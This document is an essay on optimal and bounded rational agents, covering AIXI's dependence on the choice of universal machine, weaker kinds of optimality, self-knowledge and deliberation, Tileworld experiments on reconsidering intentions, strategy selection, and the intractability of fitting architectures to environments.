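Marcus Hutter's AIXI gives more weight to simple environments. It considers, roughly, every environment that a computer could simulate, and gives environment $\nu$ the weight $w_\nu = 2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for it. An environment with a 10-bit program therefore counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program. A policy $\pi$ has the score

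$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_\nu w_\nu V_\nu^\pi,$$

where $V_\nu^\pi$ is the average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, that the policy can expect in $\nu$, with later rewards counting for less. AIXI is the policy with the highest score.

Leike and Hutter (2015) note in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a best policy, AIXI, exists if there are finitely many actions and percepts and the agent discounts the future. No computer could run AIXI, but a program can get as close to its score as we like by storing what AIXI would do for enough steps at the start. If each step counts for 10% less than the one before, copying the first 44 steps brings the program within 0.01 of AIXI's score. For every program that a computer can run, another scores higher, so there is no best agent among them. This doesn't conflict with Russell and Subramanian's result, which concerns a single machine with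 room for finitely many programs.

AIXI's place at the top depends on the choice of universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and nobody has found a neutral way to choose one. Choosing a machine amounts to choosing a programming language, so it affects the length of the shortest program. The choice makes little difference for sequence prediction alone, since changing the machine changes the number of errors by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter show that AIXI has no such guarantee.

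On some machines, a very short program describes a town that is like any other, except that the cook's kitchen closes for ever if she serves anything but tinned soup. In one version of Leike and Hutter's construction, AIXI gives this town a weight of about 0.91 and everything else together about 0.09. If AIXI is the cook and soup has an expected score of 0.3, it will serve soup, because anything else has an expected score of at most 0.09. If the town is in fact ordinary, AIXI will never find out, because the two towns look the same as long as it keeps serving soup. It would try something else only if the expected score of soup became very low.

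Leike and Hutter use the same construction to prove that for any policy a computer can run, including doing nothing, there is a machine on which that policy scores almost as high as any policy can. An AIXI defined with one machine can also score close to the minimum when we measure it with another. Each machine has a best agent, but the choice of machine, and so of best agent, is arbitrary unless some machines are more natural than others.

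Leike and Hutter call the machine in the soup example unnatural, but they don't have a general test for naturalness. One suggestion is to allow only machines that can imitate some standard machine, and be imitated by it, using short programs. But someone would still have to choose the standard. Markus Müller tried to identify natural machines by how easily each machine can simulate the others, but the distribution he was looking for does not exist. The difficulty is most serious for an agent with no experience, which is what AIXI is meant to be. A cook whose neighbours have served fish for years without losing their kitchens, by contrast, has good evidence that she isn't in the peculiar town.

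### Weaker kinds of optimality

AIXI is also Pareto optimal regardless of the machine, which means that no other agent does better in some environment without doing worse in another. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) observes that other agents certainly do better on Earth, and that nobody would want to ride in a car that AIXI was driving. Google's driving system would do worse than AIXI only in environments unrelated to driving.

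Leike and Hutter show that every agent is Pareto optimal when we include all the environments that a computer could simulate. A rival that does better than an agent somewhere must at some point act differently. But some environment gives the highest reward forever to any agent that acts as the first one does at that point, and nothing from then on to any that doesn't. The rival does worse there, so it can't do at least as well everywhere. Since every agent is Pareto optimal, we can't use Pareto optimality to tell which agents are good.

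Some researchers ask only whether an agent eventually does as well as one that knew its environment from the start. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, prove that no agent with a fixed rule for choosing its actions can do this in every computable environment. To illustrate their argument, suppose the first stall in a market always has fish worth 0.5 and the second has never had any. In one possible town, the second stall will always be empty, while in another it will sell fish worth 1 to anyone who has come ten days in a row. To do as well as possible in the first town, a cook must eventually stop spending ten days in a row at the empty stall. Because the two towns look identical to her, she will do the same in the second town and never discover the better fish. She must therefore fail in one of the two towns.

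An agent can achieve this kind of optimality by exploring at random, although Leike and Hutter listed it as impossible in 2015. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent called Inq, which is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more. Its explorations become rarer but never stop, and some last for many steps. In any computable environment, even one with an element of chance, Inq's expected score from each point onwards approaches the best possible score with probability 1, provided that it doesn't become more and more farsighted. This holds whatever weight Inq initially gives each environment, as long as every weight is above zero.

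This partly answers the worry about AIXI, because one agent can eventually do well everywhere without a special choice of machine. But the standard doesn't limit the damage an agent does before then. If a cook burns down the only kitchen on her first evening, nobody in her position could do better from then on, so she counts as optimal. Lattimore and Hutter think this problem is unavoidable for agents that must learn in environments with traps they can't escape. Many different agents could therefore meet the standard, including some that nobody would want to use.

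### Environments that respond to the agent

Lattimore and Hutter also describe a world that gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent acts differently from a certain program, and 0 otherwise. That program gets 0 at every step, while one that always does the opposite gets 1. There is a world like this for every program that always produces an action, so no such program does well in every world, even though each of these worlds has a best policy.

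The best architecture is harder to define when the world responds to the architecture itself. Suppose market traders try to tell whether a cook plans ahead or reacts to feedback. They charge planners more on the days planners shop, and they tempt feedback-driven cooks with bargains that soon disappear. The scores are invented and count dinners in ten evenings.

| Traders expect | Planner | Feedback-driven cook |
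|---|---|---|
| A planner | 3 | 7 |
| A feedback-driven cook | 8 | 4 |

If the traders always recognise the cook, the planner gets 3 and the feedback-driven cook gets 4. Neither ever gets 7 or 8, the scores the perfect match gets by taking the higher score in each row. Following feedback is the better architecture, because we have to include the traders' response in its score. A maximum therefore exists, but it isn't stable, because once the traders expect a feedback-driven cook, she would do better as a planner if they didn't notice the change.

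A cook who could change architecture every morning might do better by choosing at random. If she plans on three days in eight and follows feedback on the other five, she averages 5.5 dinners whatever the traders expect, and no other mixture guarantees as many. This works only if the traders can't tell in advance which kind of day it will be. If they could, she would again have to choose between 3 dinners and 4.

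*Embedded Agency* discusses agents that are part of the world they reason about. For such agents, it is difficult even to say what an option would achieve. Suppose an agent must choose between a five-dollar note and a ten-dollar note. It knows its own program, and takes whichever note it can prove to be worth more. In ordinary logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. So if the agent will take the five dollars, it is true that if it takes the ten it will get nothing. An agent that found a proof of this would take the five dollars, and its statement about the ten would be true in the logical sense because it did not take the ten.

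Ten dollars is plainly better than five, so this case does have a maximum. But the agent needs to know what would happen if it acted differently, and it can't get a useful answer from ordinary logic. An observer can easily compare the notes because she isn't trying to predict her own choice. The same paper also points out that an agent smaller than its world can't contain a complete model of it, which would have to include a model of the agent. Someone outside could still rank such agents by their results, but we couldn't assume that the best of them would know everything relevant to its choices.

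### An agent that knows what it will do

An agent that did know everything might be worse off. Baker, in *Deliberators Must Be Imperfect*, argues that a perfectly rational agent can't know everything, which would make Smith's ideal agent impossible. In outline:

1. A perfectly rational agent who knows that she will do something can't deliberate about whether to do it.
2. Every perfectly rational agent can deliberate about some possible action.
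3. An agent who knows everything knows, for every possible action, whether she will do it.
4. So no agent is both perfectly rational and all-knowing.

Baker restricts the first premise to knowledge from sources other than the agent's own decision, such as a brain scan or the laws of psychology. Someone may know what she will do because she has just decided to do it, and this doesn't make her decision pointless. Baker also restricts the premise to certainty. A man may know from experience that he won't finish a paper without a deadline, but it is still worth his while to consider trying. The restricted premise would still apply to an agent who knew everything, because she would have other sources of knowledge about all her actions and would be certain of what she knew.

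Baker also argues that such an agent would have to think like a fatalist. Suppose she is certain that she will go to the market. She can't give up this belief at will, and no new evidence could rationally change her mind. A coherent person can't decide to do something while remaining certain that she won't. So she can't decide to stay at home, and going to the market is inevitable for her. A less rational person might be able to decide against her own certainty.

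Smith could reply that an ideal agent doesn't need to deliberate, because her desires already lead her to do the right thing. But he values agents who would remain rational in many different circumstances, and Baker points out that deliberation could help an agent correct a bad desire if she acquired one.

In Smith's theory, the ideal agent has no independent basis for setting aside what she knows about her own future while she deliberates, because her choices determine what people have reason to do. A teacher can ignore a student's taste in music when grading a paper because he already knows that it is irrelevant to the grade. Baker compares setting the knowledge aside to aiming an arrow into the wind to hit a target, which makes no sense if the target is defined as wherever a perfectly straight shot would land.

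Treating the ideal agent as an adviser seems more promising, because she could know everything about the person she advises without knowing her own future. But Smith's adviser is that same person made ideal. Baker argues that if she knows everything about the person, she knows what the person would do if made ideal, and so what she herself would do. She could be ignorant of this one fact, but then she couldn't advise on some choices. Baker imagines that the only way to defeat an army of demons is to drink a potion that makes the drinker ideal. An adviser who doesn't know whether the drinker would then fight the demons or join them can't advise on whether to drink it.

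This is an objection to Smith, who wants a theory for every circumstance, but it is a weak reason for giving up advisers altogether. Very few choices depend on what someone would do if she became perfect. The man choosing between the apple and the chocolate could still get useful advice from an adviser who didn't know this one thing.

The best available agent might then be a nearly perfect one, but Baker finds at least three candidates. One doesn't know her own future actions. Another knows everything but can't control her motives by deliberating. The third deliberates despite knowing the outcome, which takes a kind of double-mindedness. They may give conflicting advice, and nobody has a scale for comparing ignorance, lack of self-control and incoherence. Ignorance isn't clearly the least serious of these flaws, because an agent who doesn't know her own future actions must also be ignorant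 of many facts that imply them, or fail to draw obvious conclusions from what she knows. If Baker is right, there is no perfect agent, and there may be several that no other agent surpasses, so treating one of them as the ideal would be arbitrary.

He directs this argument at theories that explain all reasons for action by what an ideal agent would choose, and it has much less force against performance benchmarks. A caching rule that is given every future request doesn't have to predict its own next action. Russell and Subramanian's perfectly rational agent knows only what it has perceived, and a designer can define it from outside by comparing scores.

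## What happens when architectures are matched to environments

In 1990 the computer scientists Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette described Tileworld, a simulated world for testing which ways of thinking suit which environments. A robot moves about a grid and scores points by pushing tiles into holes. Obstacles block its way, and holes appear and vanish while it is deciding what to do. Experimenters can adjust the robot and the world separately, but the scoring stays the same, so the robot's task does not change. Their paper, *Introducing the Tileworld*, suggested that the right way for an agent to manage its own reasoning depends largely on its environment.

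Researchers later used the grid to test agents modelled on Bratman's account of planning. Such an agent picks a hole, plans a route and follows it, reconsidering from time to time. If it never reconsiders, it may walk to a hole that has already disappeared. If it reconsiders constantly, it never carries out its plan, like the woman in the failed state who never opened her pharmacy.

### Bold and cautious agents

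In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) compared bold agents, which carry out a whole plan before reconsidering, with cautious agents, which reconsider at every step. They used a simpler version of the grid without tiles, where an agent scores just by reaching a hole. They found that an agent's performance depended on how often it reconsidered, how fast the world changed, how much information it had and how reliably its actions worked.

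Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, ran both kinds of agent on a grid of 20 by 20 squares. A new hole appeared every 60 to 240 ticks of the world's clock and lasted for 240 to 960 ticks. They varied the number of ticks per move from 1 to 80. At 1 tick per move, a hole lasts at least 240 moves, and an agent can cross the grid in 19. At 80 ticks per move, a hole lasts only 3 to 12 moves, so many holes vanish before any agent could reach them.

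When planning took no time, the bold agent did better in slow worlds. The cautious agent overtook it once the world sped up to about 28 ticks per move, a speed at which a hole lasts roughly 9 to 34 moves. The bold agent's lead in slow worlds is a little surprising, since rethinking took the cautious agent no time. Both agents always chose the closest hole, though, so the cautious one turned aside whenever a closer hole appeared. In a slow world, it would presumably have done better to finish its trip.

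Planning usually takes time. If each plan takes four steps to make, a bold agent plans once and reaches a hole ten squares away in 14 steps, while a cautious agent, which plans again before every move, needs 50. In the experiments, the cautious agent's performance fell most as planning took longer.

These results support Millgram's claim that what helps an agent in one environment can make it fail in another, though only on a small scale, because both agents are planners and differ in a single setting. They also show why the definition of the mission matters. If each hole is a separate mission, the bold agent has more determination than the cautious one at every speed, even where it scores worse. If the mission is to reach as many holes as possible, dropping a plan can be part of keeping to the mission. Someone who defined an ideal agent by its determination would have to specify which mission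 they meant.

### An agent that decides when to reconsider

Schut and Wooldridge also built an adaptive agent, which decides for itself when to rethink. They borrowed a method from Russell and Wefald that treats thinking as one more action, worth taking only if the likely improvement outweighs the cost of the time. On the grid, the agent rethinks when

$$d > \frac{\bar d}{h},$$

where $d$ is the distance to the hole it is heading for, $\bar d$ is the average distance to a square on the grid, and $h$ is the agent's estimate of how many holes have appeared since it last thought. If the average distance is 10 and the agent estimates that two holes have appeared, it carries on towards a hole 4 squares away but rethinks if it still has 8 squares to go.

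When planning took no time, the adaptive agent beat both others at every speed. When each plan took four steps, it reached about as many holes as the bold agent but made far fewer moves. Schut and Wooldridge count this as a win, which is fair if the number of moves matters, but it was a draw if only holes matter. The adaptive agent also reconsidered more often when planning took longer, which gave the world more time to change while the agent planned.

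The experimenters told this agent in advance how fast holes appear, and the rate never changed during a run, so its rule is good guidance for someone who already knows what sort of environment she is in. A cook who can't tell a bad week from the start of a famine would first have to estimate $h$. Schut and Wooldridge proposed that future agents should learn these rates themselves. Philosophers have not settled the wider question of when such an agent ought to undo a commitment, and Cariani looks for principles to answer it in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*.

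### How far from the best?

In these experiments, an agent's effectiveness is its score divided by the score it could in principle have achieved, which amounts to the share of all the holes it reached. At the fastest speed, a new hole appears somewhere among 400 squares about every two moves, so no agent could reach them all. An effectiveness of 0.3 might therefore be poor or close to the best any agent could manage.

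Simari and Parsons, in *On Approximating the Best Decision for an Autonomous Agent*, tried to find out which. They described the grid as a Markov decision process, which lists every state the world can be in, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the reward for each action. A computer can use this to calculate the best action in every state. An agent with the resulting table can look up its next move, so it doesn't need plans. Because this agent has a different architecture from a planner, comparing the two is a better test of matching than comparing bold and cautious agents.

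A state consists of the agent's position and the pattern of holes. On a grid with $n$ squares along each side, the agent can be in $n^2$ places and every square may or may not have a hole, so the number of states is

$$n^2 \times 2^{n^2}.$$

| Grid | Number of states |
|---|---|
| 3 by 3 | 4,608 |
| 4 by 4 | 1,048,576 |
| 5 by 5 | 838,860,800 |
| 6 by 6 | 2,473,901,162,496 |
| 7 by 7 | about $3 \times 10^{16}$ |
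| 20 by 20 | about $10^{123}$ |

Simari and Parsons put the limit for a reasonable computer at a 4 by 4 grid, or perhaps 5 by 5. Planners can handle much larger grids because planning time grows only in proportion to the size of the world.

For larger grids, Simari and Parsons solved simplified versions of the problem. In one, the agent acts as if only the three closest holes existed, which reduces the 7 by 7 grid to 962,801 states. In another, it sees a window of 7 by 7 squares made up of four overlapping 4 by 4 grids, looks up the best move in each of the four, and makes the most promising one. All these simplifications leave out useful information. An agent that considers only the closest hole, for example, can't choose sensibly between two equally close holes when one is next to a cluster of others. Scores got worse when the agent was told how crowded the area around each hole was, although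 this information should have helped.

On the 7 by 7 grid, the three-hole version did best, beating a planner based on Schut's work even when planning took no time. On the 20 by 20 grid, the planner did far better than the approximations in slow worlds and never did worse, although each plan took two steps to make. In very fast worlds the scores were close, since most holes vanished before any agent could reach them.

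Nobody could calculate the optimum for the large grid, so the planner beat only an approximation of it. That approximation was at a disadvantage because its window covered 49 squares, while the planner could see all 400. Simari and Parsons call their work preliminary and their approximations somewhat crude, and they leave open whether better ones would win on large grids.

The optimum is equally well defined on both grids, but it is much more useful for measurement on the small one. The best possible score is at least as high as any score an agent achieves. The approximation beat the planner on the 7 by 7 grid, so the planner fell short of the optimum by at least the difference between their scores. On the 20 by 20 grid, the approximations scored lower than the planner, so their scores can't be used to tell how far it fell short. An engineer choosing a method can use whichever does better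 on a grid the size of hers.

### People who switch strategies

People also choose between strategies for deciding. Lieder and Griffiths propose in *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning* that people learn to predict, from a few visible features of a problem, how well each strategy will do. As in resource-rational analysis, a strategy's value is the expected value of its result minus a penalty for using it, here mainly for the time it takes.

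Suppose someone is choosing between gambles and her time is worth $7 an hour (a figure from one of their simulations), or about 0.2 cents a second. Weighing every payoff takes her 40 seconds and wins $7.00 on average. Looking only at the most probable outcome takes 8 seconds and wins $6.80. After subtracting the cost of her time, the careful strategy is worth $6.92 and the quick one $6.78. But if one outcome were so likely that the quick strategy won $6.98, it would be worth $6.96 and she should use it.

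Payne, Bettman and Johnson found a pattern like this in 1988. Their participants chose between gambles with payoffs of up to $9.99 and had to click on a payoff to see it, so the experimenters could record what they looked at. Someone who weighs everything spends about a quarter of her time on the payoffs for the most probable outcome, while someone using a shortcut may spend all of it there. Participants concentrated more on the most probable outcome when they had only 15 seconds, and when that outcome was much more likely than the others. They adjusted their strategy from one gamble to the next, even though the different kinds of gamble came in random order and nobody told them how they had done. Lieder and Griffiths's model makes the same adjustments in simulation, after practising on other gambles.

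To observe directly how people choose strategies, Lieder and Griffiths taught 100 people two methods of sorting a list of numbers. Cocktail sort goes back and forth along the list swapping neighbours, so it is quick when the list is short or already nearly in order. Merge sort puts small groups in order and then combines them, which takes about the same time whatever the starting order. In pilot studies, people took about 0.19 seconds per comparison and 0.31 seconds per move with cocktail sort, and 1.10 and 0.52 seconds with merge sort. By a rough estimate, sorting 64 numbers in reverse order would take about 17 minutes with cocktail sort and less than 11 with merge sort.

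The participants then said which method they would use for each of 18 lists, knowing they would have to carry out one of their choices.

| Type of list | Better method | Average correct choices out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Long, nearly reversed | Merge sort | 4.90 |
| Long, nearly in order | Cocktail sort | 4.21 |
| Short, nearly in order | Cocktail sort | 4.38 |

They made about 13.5 correct choices out of 18. Someone who always chose cocktail sort would have been right 12 times, so by this count they closed about a quarter of the gap between the best single method and a perfect score. Scoring by time would give a different figure, because a wrong choice wastes more time on a long list than on a short one.

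Even so, the experiment is good evidence that people match methods to problems and don't just learn which method is best on average. Cocktail sort was faster on most of the practice lists, so a person who learned only averages would have kept using it. Instead, 83% of the participants chose merge sort more often where it was better than where it was worse. Lieder and Griffiths's model had predicted 70.5%. Theories based on averages explain how people adapt when all their problems are of one type, as Lieder and Griffiths found in *When to use which heuristic* (2015), but they don't explain how people switch methods from one decision to the next.

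Matching was very easy in these conditions because the participants had practised both methods and could see at a glance how long a list was and roughly how well ordered it was. Someone in an unfamiliar situation may not know which features matter or have a suitable strategy to switch to. *Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice* addresses the lack of a suitable strategy with a computer method that searches for good strategies instead of choosing from a given set, and tests the method's predictions on over 2,300 people. The method rediscovered two strategies that psychologists already knew, one that relies on a single consideration and one that weighs them all. But the search still needs a description of the task and a way of scoring the results.

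### Scoring a choice of algorithm

Engineers have the same problem when several programs can do one job. *Algorithm selection by rational metareasoning as a model of human strategy selection* (Lieder, Plunkett and colleagues, 2014) applied this theory to computers choosing between sorting algorithms, and its method did better than existing ones. Researchers usually compare such selectors with the virtual best solver, which spends no time choosing. Real selectors do spend time choosing, and the invented running times below, in seconds for two equally common kinds of puzzle, show how much this can matter.

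| Program | Puzzle X | Puzzle Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 10 | 60 | 35 |
| Program B | 40 | 20 | 30 |
| Virtual best solver | 10 | 20 | 15 |

A selector that examines each puzzle for 9 seconds and always picks the right program averages 24 seconds. This closes only 40% of the gap between program B's average of 30 seconds and the 15 seconds the selector would average without the examination. If it picked the right program 80% of the time, it would average 31 seconds, and running program B on every puzzle would be faster. Matching is worthwhile only when the differences between programs are large enough to outweigh the time lost to examination and mistakes.

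The virtual best solver is well defined because researchers can run every program on every problem and record the results. In the recent work on finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities, for example, all the programs have the same task, and the cities' positions don't depend on which program is running. So the virtual best solver's score is the average of the best result for each set of cities.

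### Deciding how to decide

A selector also has to decide how long to examine each puzzle, and it could spend time on that decision. Deciding how to make that decision may require another decision, and so on without end. According to Lieder and Griffiths, this regress is one reason psychologists gave up the idea that people choose strategies by weighing their advantages and disadvantages. Another is that a full analysis would usually take longer than the most accurate strategy.

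Lieder and Griffiths answer that people can do the weighing approximately and very quickly. Someone who has learned how much each feature matters can estimate a strategy's value by adding up a few weighted numbers. They think a simple network of neurons could do this in a fraction of a second. Russell and Wefald avoid the regress in a similar way. Their agent considers one piece of thinking at a time and assumes that it will act immediately afterwards. The adaptive agent on the grid only has to compare two numbers.

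An endless series of choices needn't take an endless time. If each level of choosing took a tenth as long as the one below it, and the lowest took $t$ seconds, the total would be

$$t + \frac{t}{10} + \frac{t}{100} + \cdots = \frac{10}{9}\,t.$$

But no real agent can go through infinitely many levels. Eventually it has to use a procedure it didn't choose, which may have come from habit, training, evolution or a designer.

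This is not irrational, and an observer can still judge whether the procedure was a good one by comparing it with others, as bounded optimality does with whole programs. The regress is a more serious problem for guidance. No set of instructions can tell an agent to choose everything it does, because the agent needs some way of following the instructions before it can choose anything.

Choosing well takes work, and learning lets people do most of it in advance. The participants who chose well between sorting methods had already spent time practising both. Someone who meets a new kind of problem has no such practice, and a procedure she inherited may suit an environment that no longer exists.

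### Why fitting a mind to a world is hard

If agents have to start with procedures they didn't choose, something else must have fitted those procedures to their environment. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, prove that this is extremely difficult in general. They consider three theories of how people cope with decisions that are too hard to work out exactly:

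- Resource-rational theories hold that people use heuristics that make the best use of limited minds.
- The theory of the adaptive toolbox, which Gigerenzer defends, holds that people use simple heuristics that work well enough in the right setting.
- Massive modularity holds that the mind consists entirely of specialised parts, each of which handles one kind of situation and uses only some of the available information.

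All three theories make individual decisions easy, and all three rely on evolution to have fitted the mind to its surroundings.

Rich and colleagues describe evolution's task as a single problem. Given a set $S$ of situations and a class of permitted architectures, find an architecture $C$ from the class such that

$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} m\big(C(p(s)),\,s\big) \;\ge\; v_{\min}.$$

Here $p(s)$ is how situation $s$ appears to the agent, $C(p(s))$ is what the architecture does in response, and $m$ scores this response from 0 to 1. The average score must reach the threshold $v_{\min}$. For resource-rational architectures, the resources used to run $C$ must also stay below a limit.

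For each of the three theories, this problem is NP-hard. Nearly all computer scientists believe that no method can solve every large case of an NP-hard problem in a reasonable time, though nobody has proved it. A large number of possibilities alone doesn't make a problem NP-hard. A pack of cards can be in about $8 \times 10^{67}$ orders, but most people can sort one in a few minutes.

The proof starts from a puzzle that computer scientists already know to be hard. A host has 30 guests and a list of trios who would enjoy one another's company, and she wants to know whether she can seat everyone at ten tables of three using only trios from the list. Rich and colleagues show how to quickly translate any puzzle of this kind into a problem of fitting an architecture to a set of situations. A fast method for fitting architectures would therefore also solve the seating puzzles quickly, and hardly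 anyone expects to find a fast method for those.

Lowering the standard doesn't solve the problem, because the result holds for theories that require only good enough decisions as well as for those that require the best. *Demons of Ecological Rationality* (Otworowska, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2017) had already reached a related result about toolboxes. *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox* argues that an adaptation process would need astronomical resources to guarantee even minimal rationality. That is awkward for anyone who says that people ought to use simple heuristics because such heuristics are manageable. People can easily apply a heuristic that suits their environment, but they aren't guaranteed to have one.

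An agent that always tries to maximise expected utility is surprisingly easy to produce. Evolution would only have to supply one general procedure, which goes through every combination of actions and possible situations and picks the action with the highest value. This procedure has a short description but takes far too long to run, so the work is hard either for evolution or for the agent.

Rich and colleagues agree that evolution is blind, but they argue that random search is subject to the same limits as other methods of computation. This is their reply to the objection that evolution has no goal and so can't be trying to solve anything. They make the same argument about cultural evolution. Small changes to the definitions don't seem to avoid the limits either.

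The proofs don't rule out lucky matches or easy cases, because they concern methods that would work for every possible set of situations. It takes anyone less than a minute to fit an architecture to the three environments in the table of cooks. Rich and colleagues suggest that the real world must be "friendly" in some way, since the tasks creatures face tend to be ones they can solve, though they admit that this isn't yet an explanation. If they had to guess, they would say that evolution did only part of the matching and left people able to put together their own strategies. The sorting experiment fits this suggestion, but it involved only two methods, both of which the experimenters had taught the participants.

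An observer with a list of situations can add up the scores of two architectures and say which is better. But she may have no practical way to find the best architecture, so she can't always say how far the better of the two falls short of it. Caches are easier to judge because we can work out the best possible score, which is MIN's.

This affects environment-relative standards as much as ideal ones. Morton can say whether Herb's short-term habit or a long-term one serves him better where he lives, but neither she nor Herb has a reliable method for finding the best habit in every neighbourhood. An ideally polymorphic agent would have to solve the fitting problem again each time its environment changed. With unlimited computing power, it could solve it by trying every architecture on a finite list. The proofs therefore don't show that such an agent is incoherent, but they give strong reason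 to think that no agent with ordinary resources could reliably become one.
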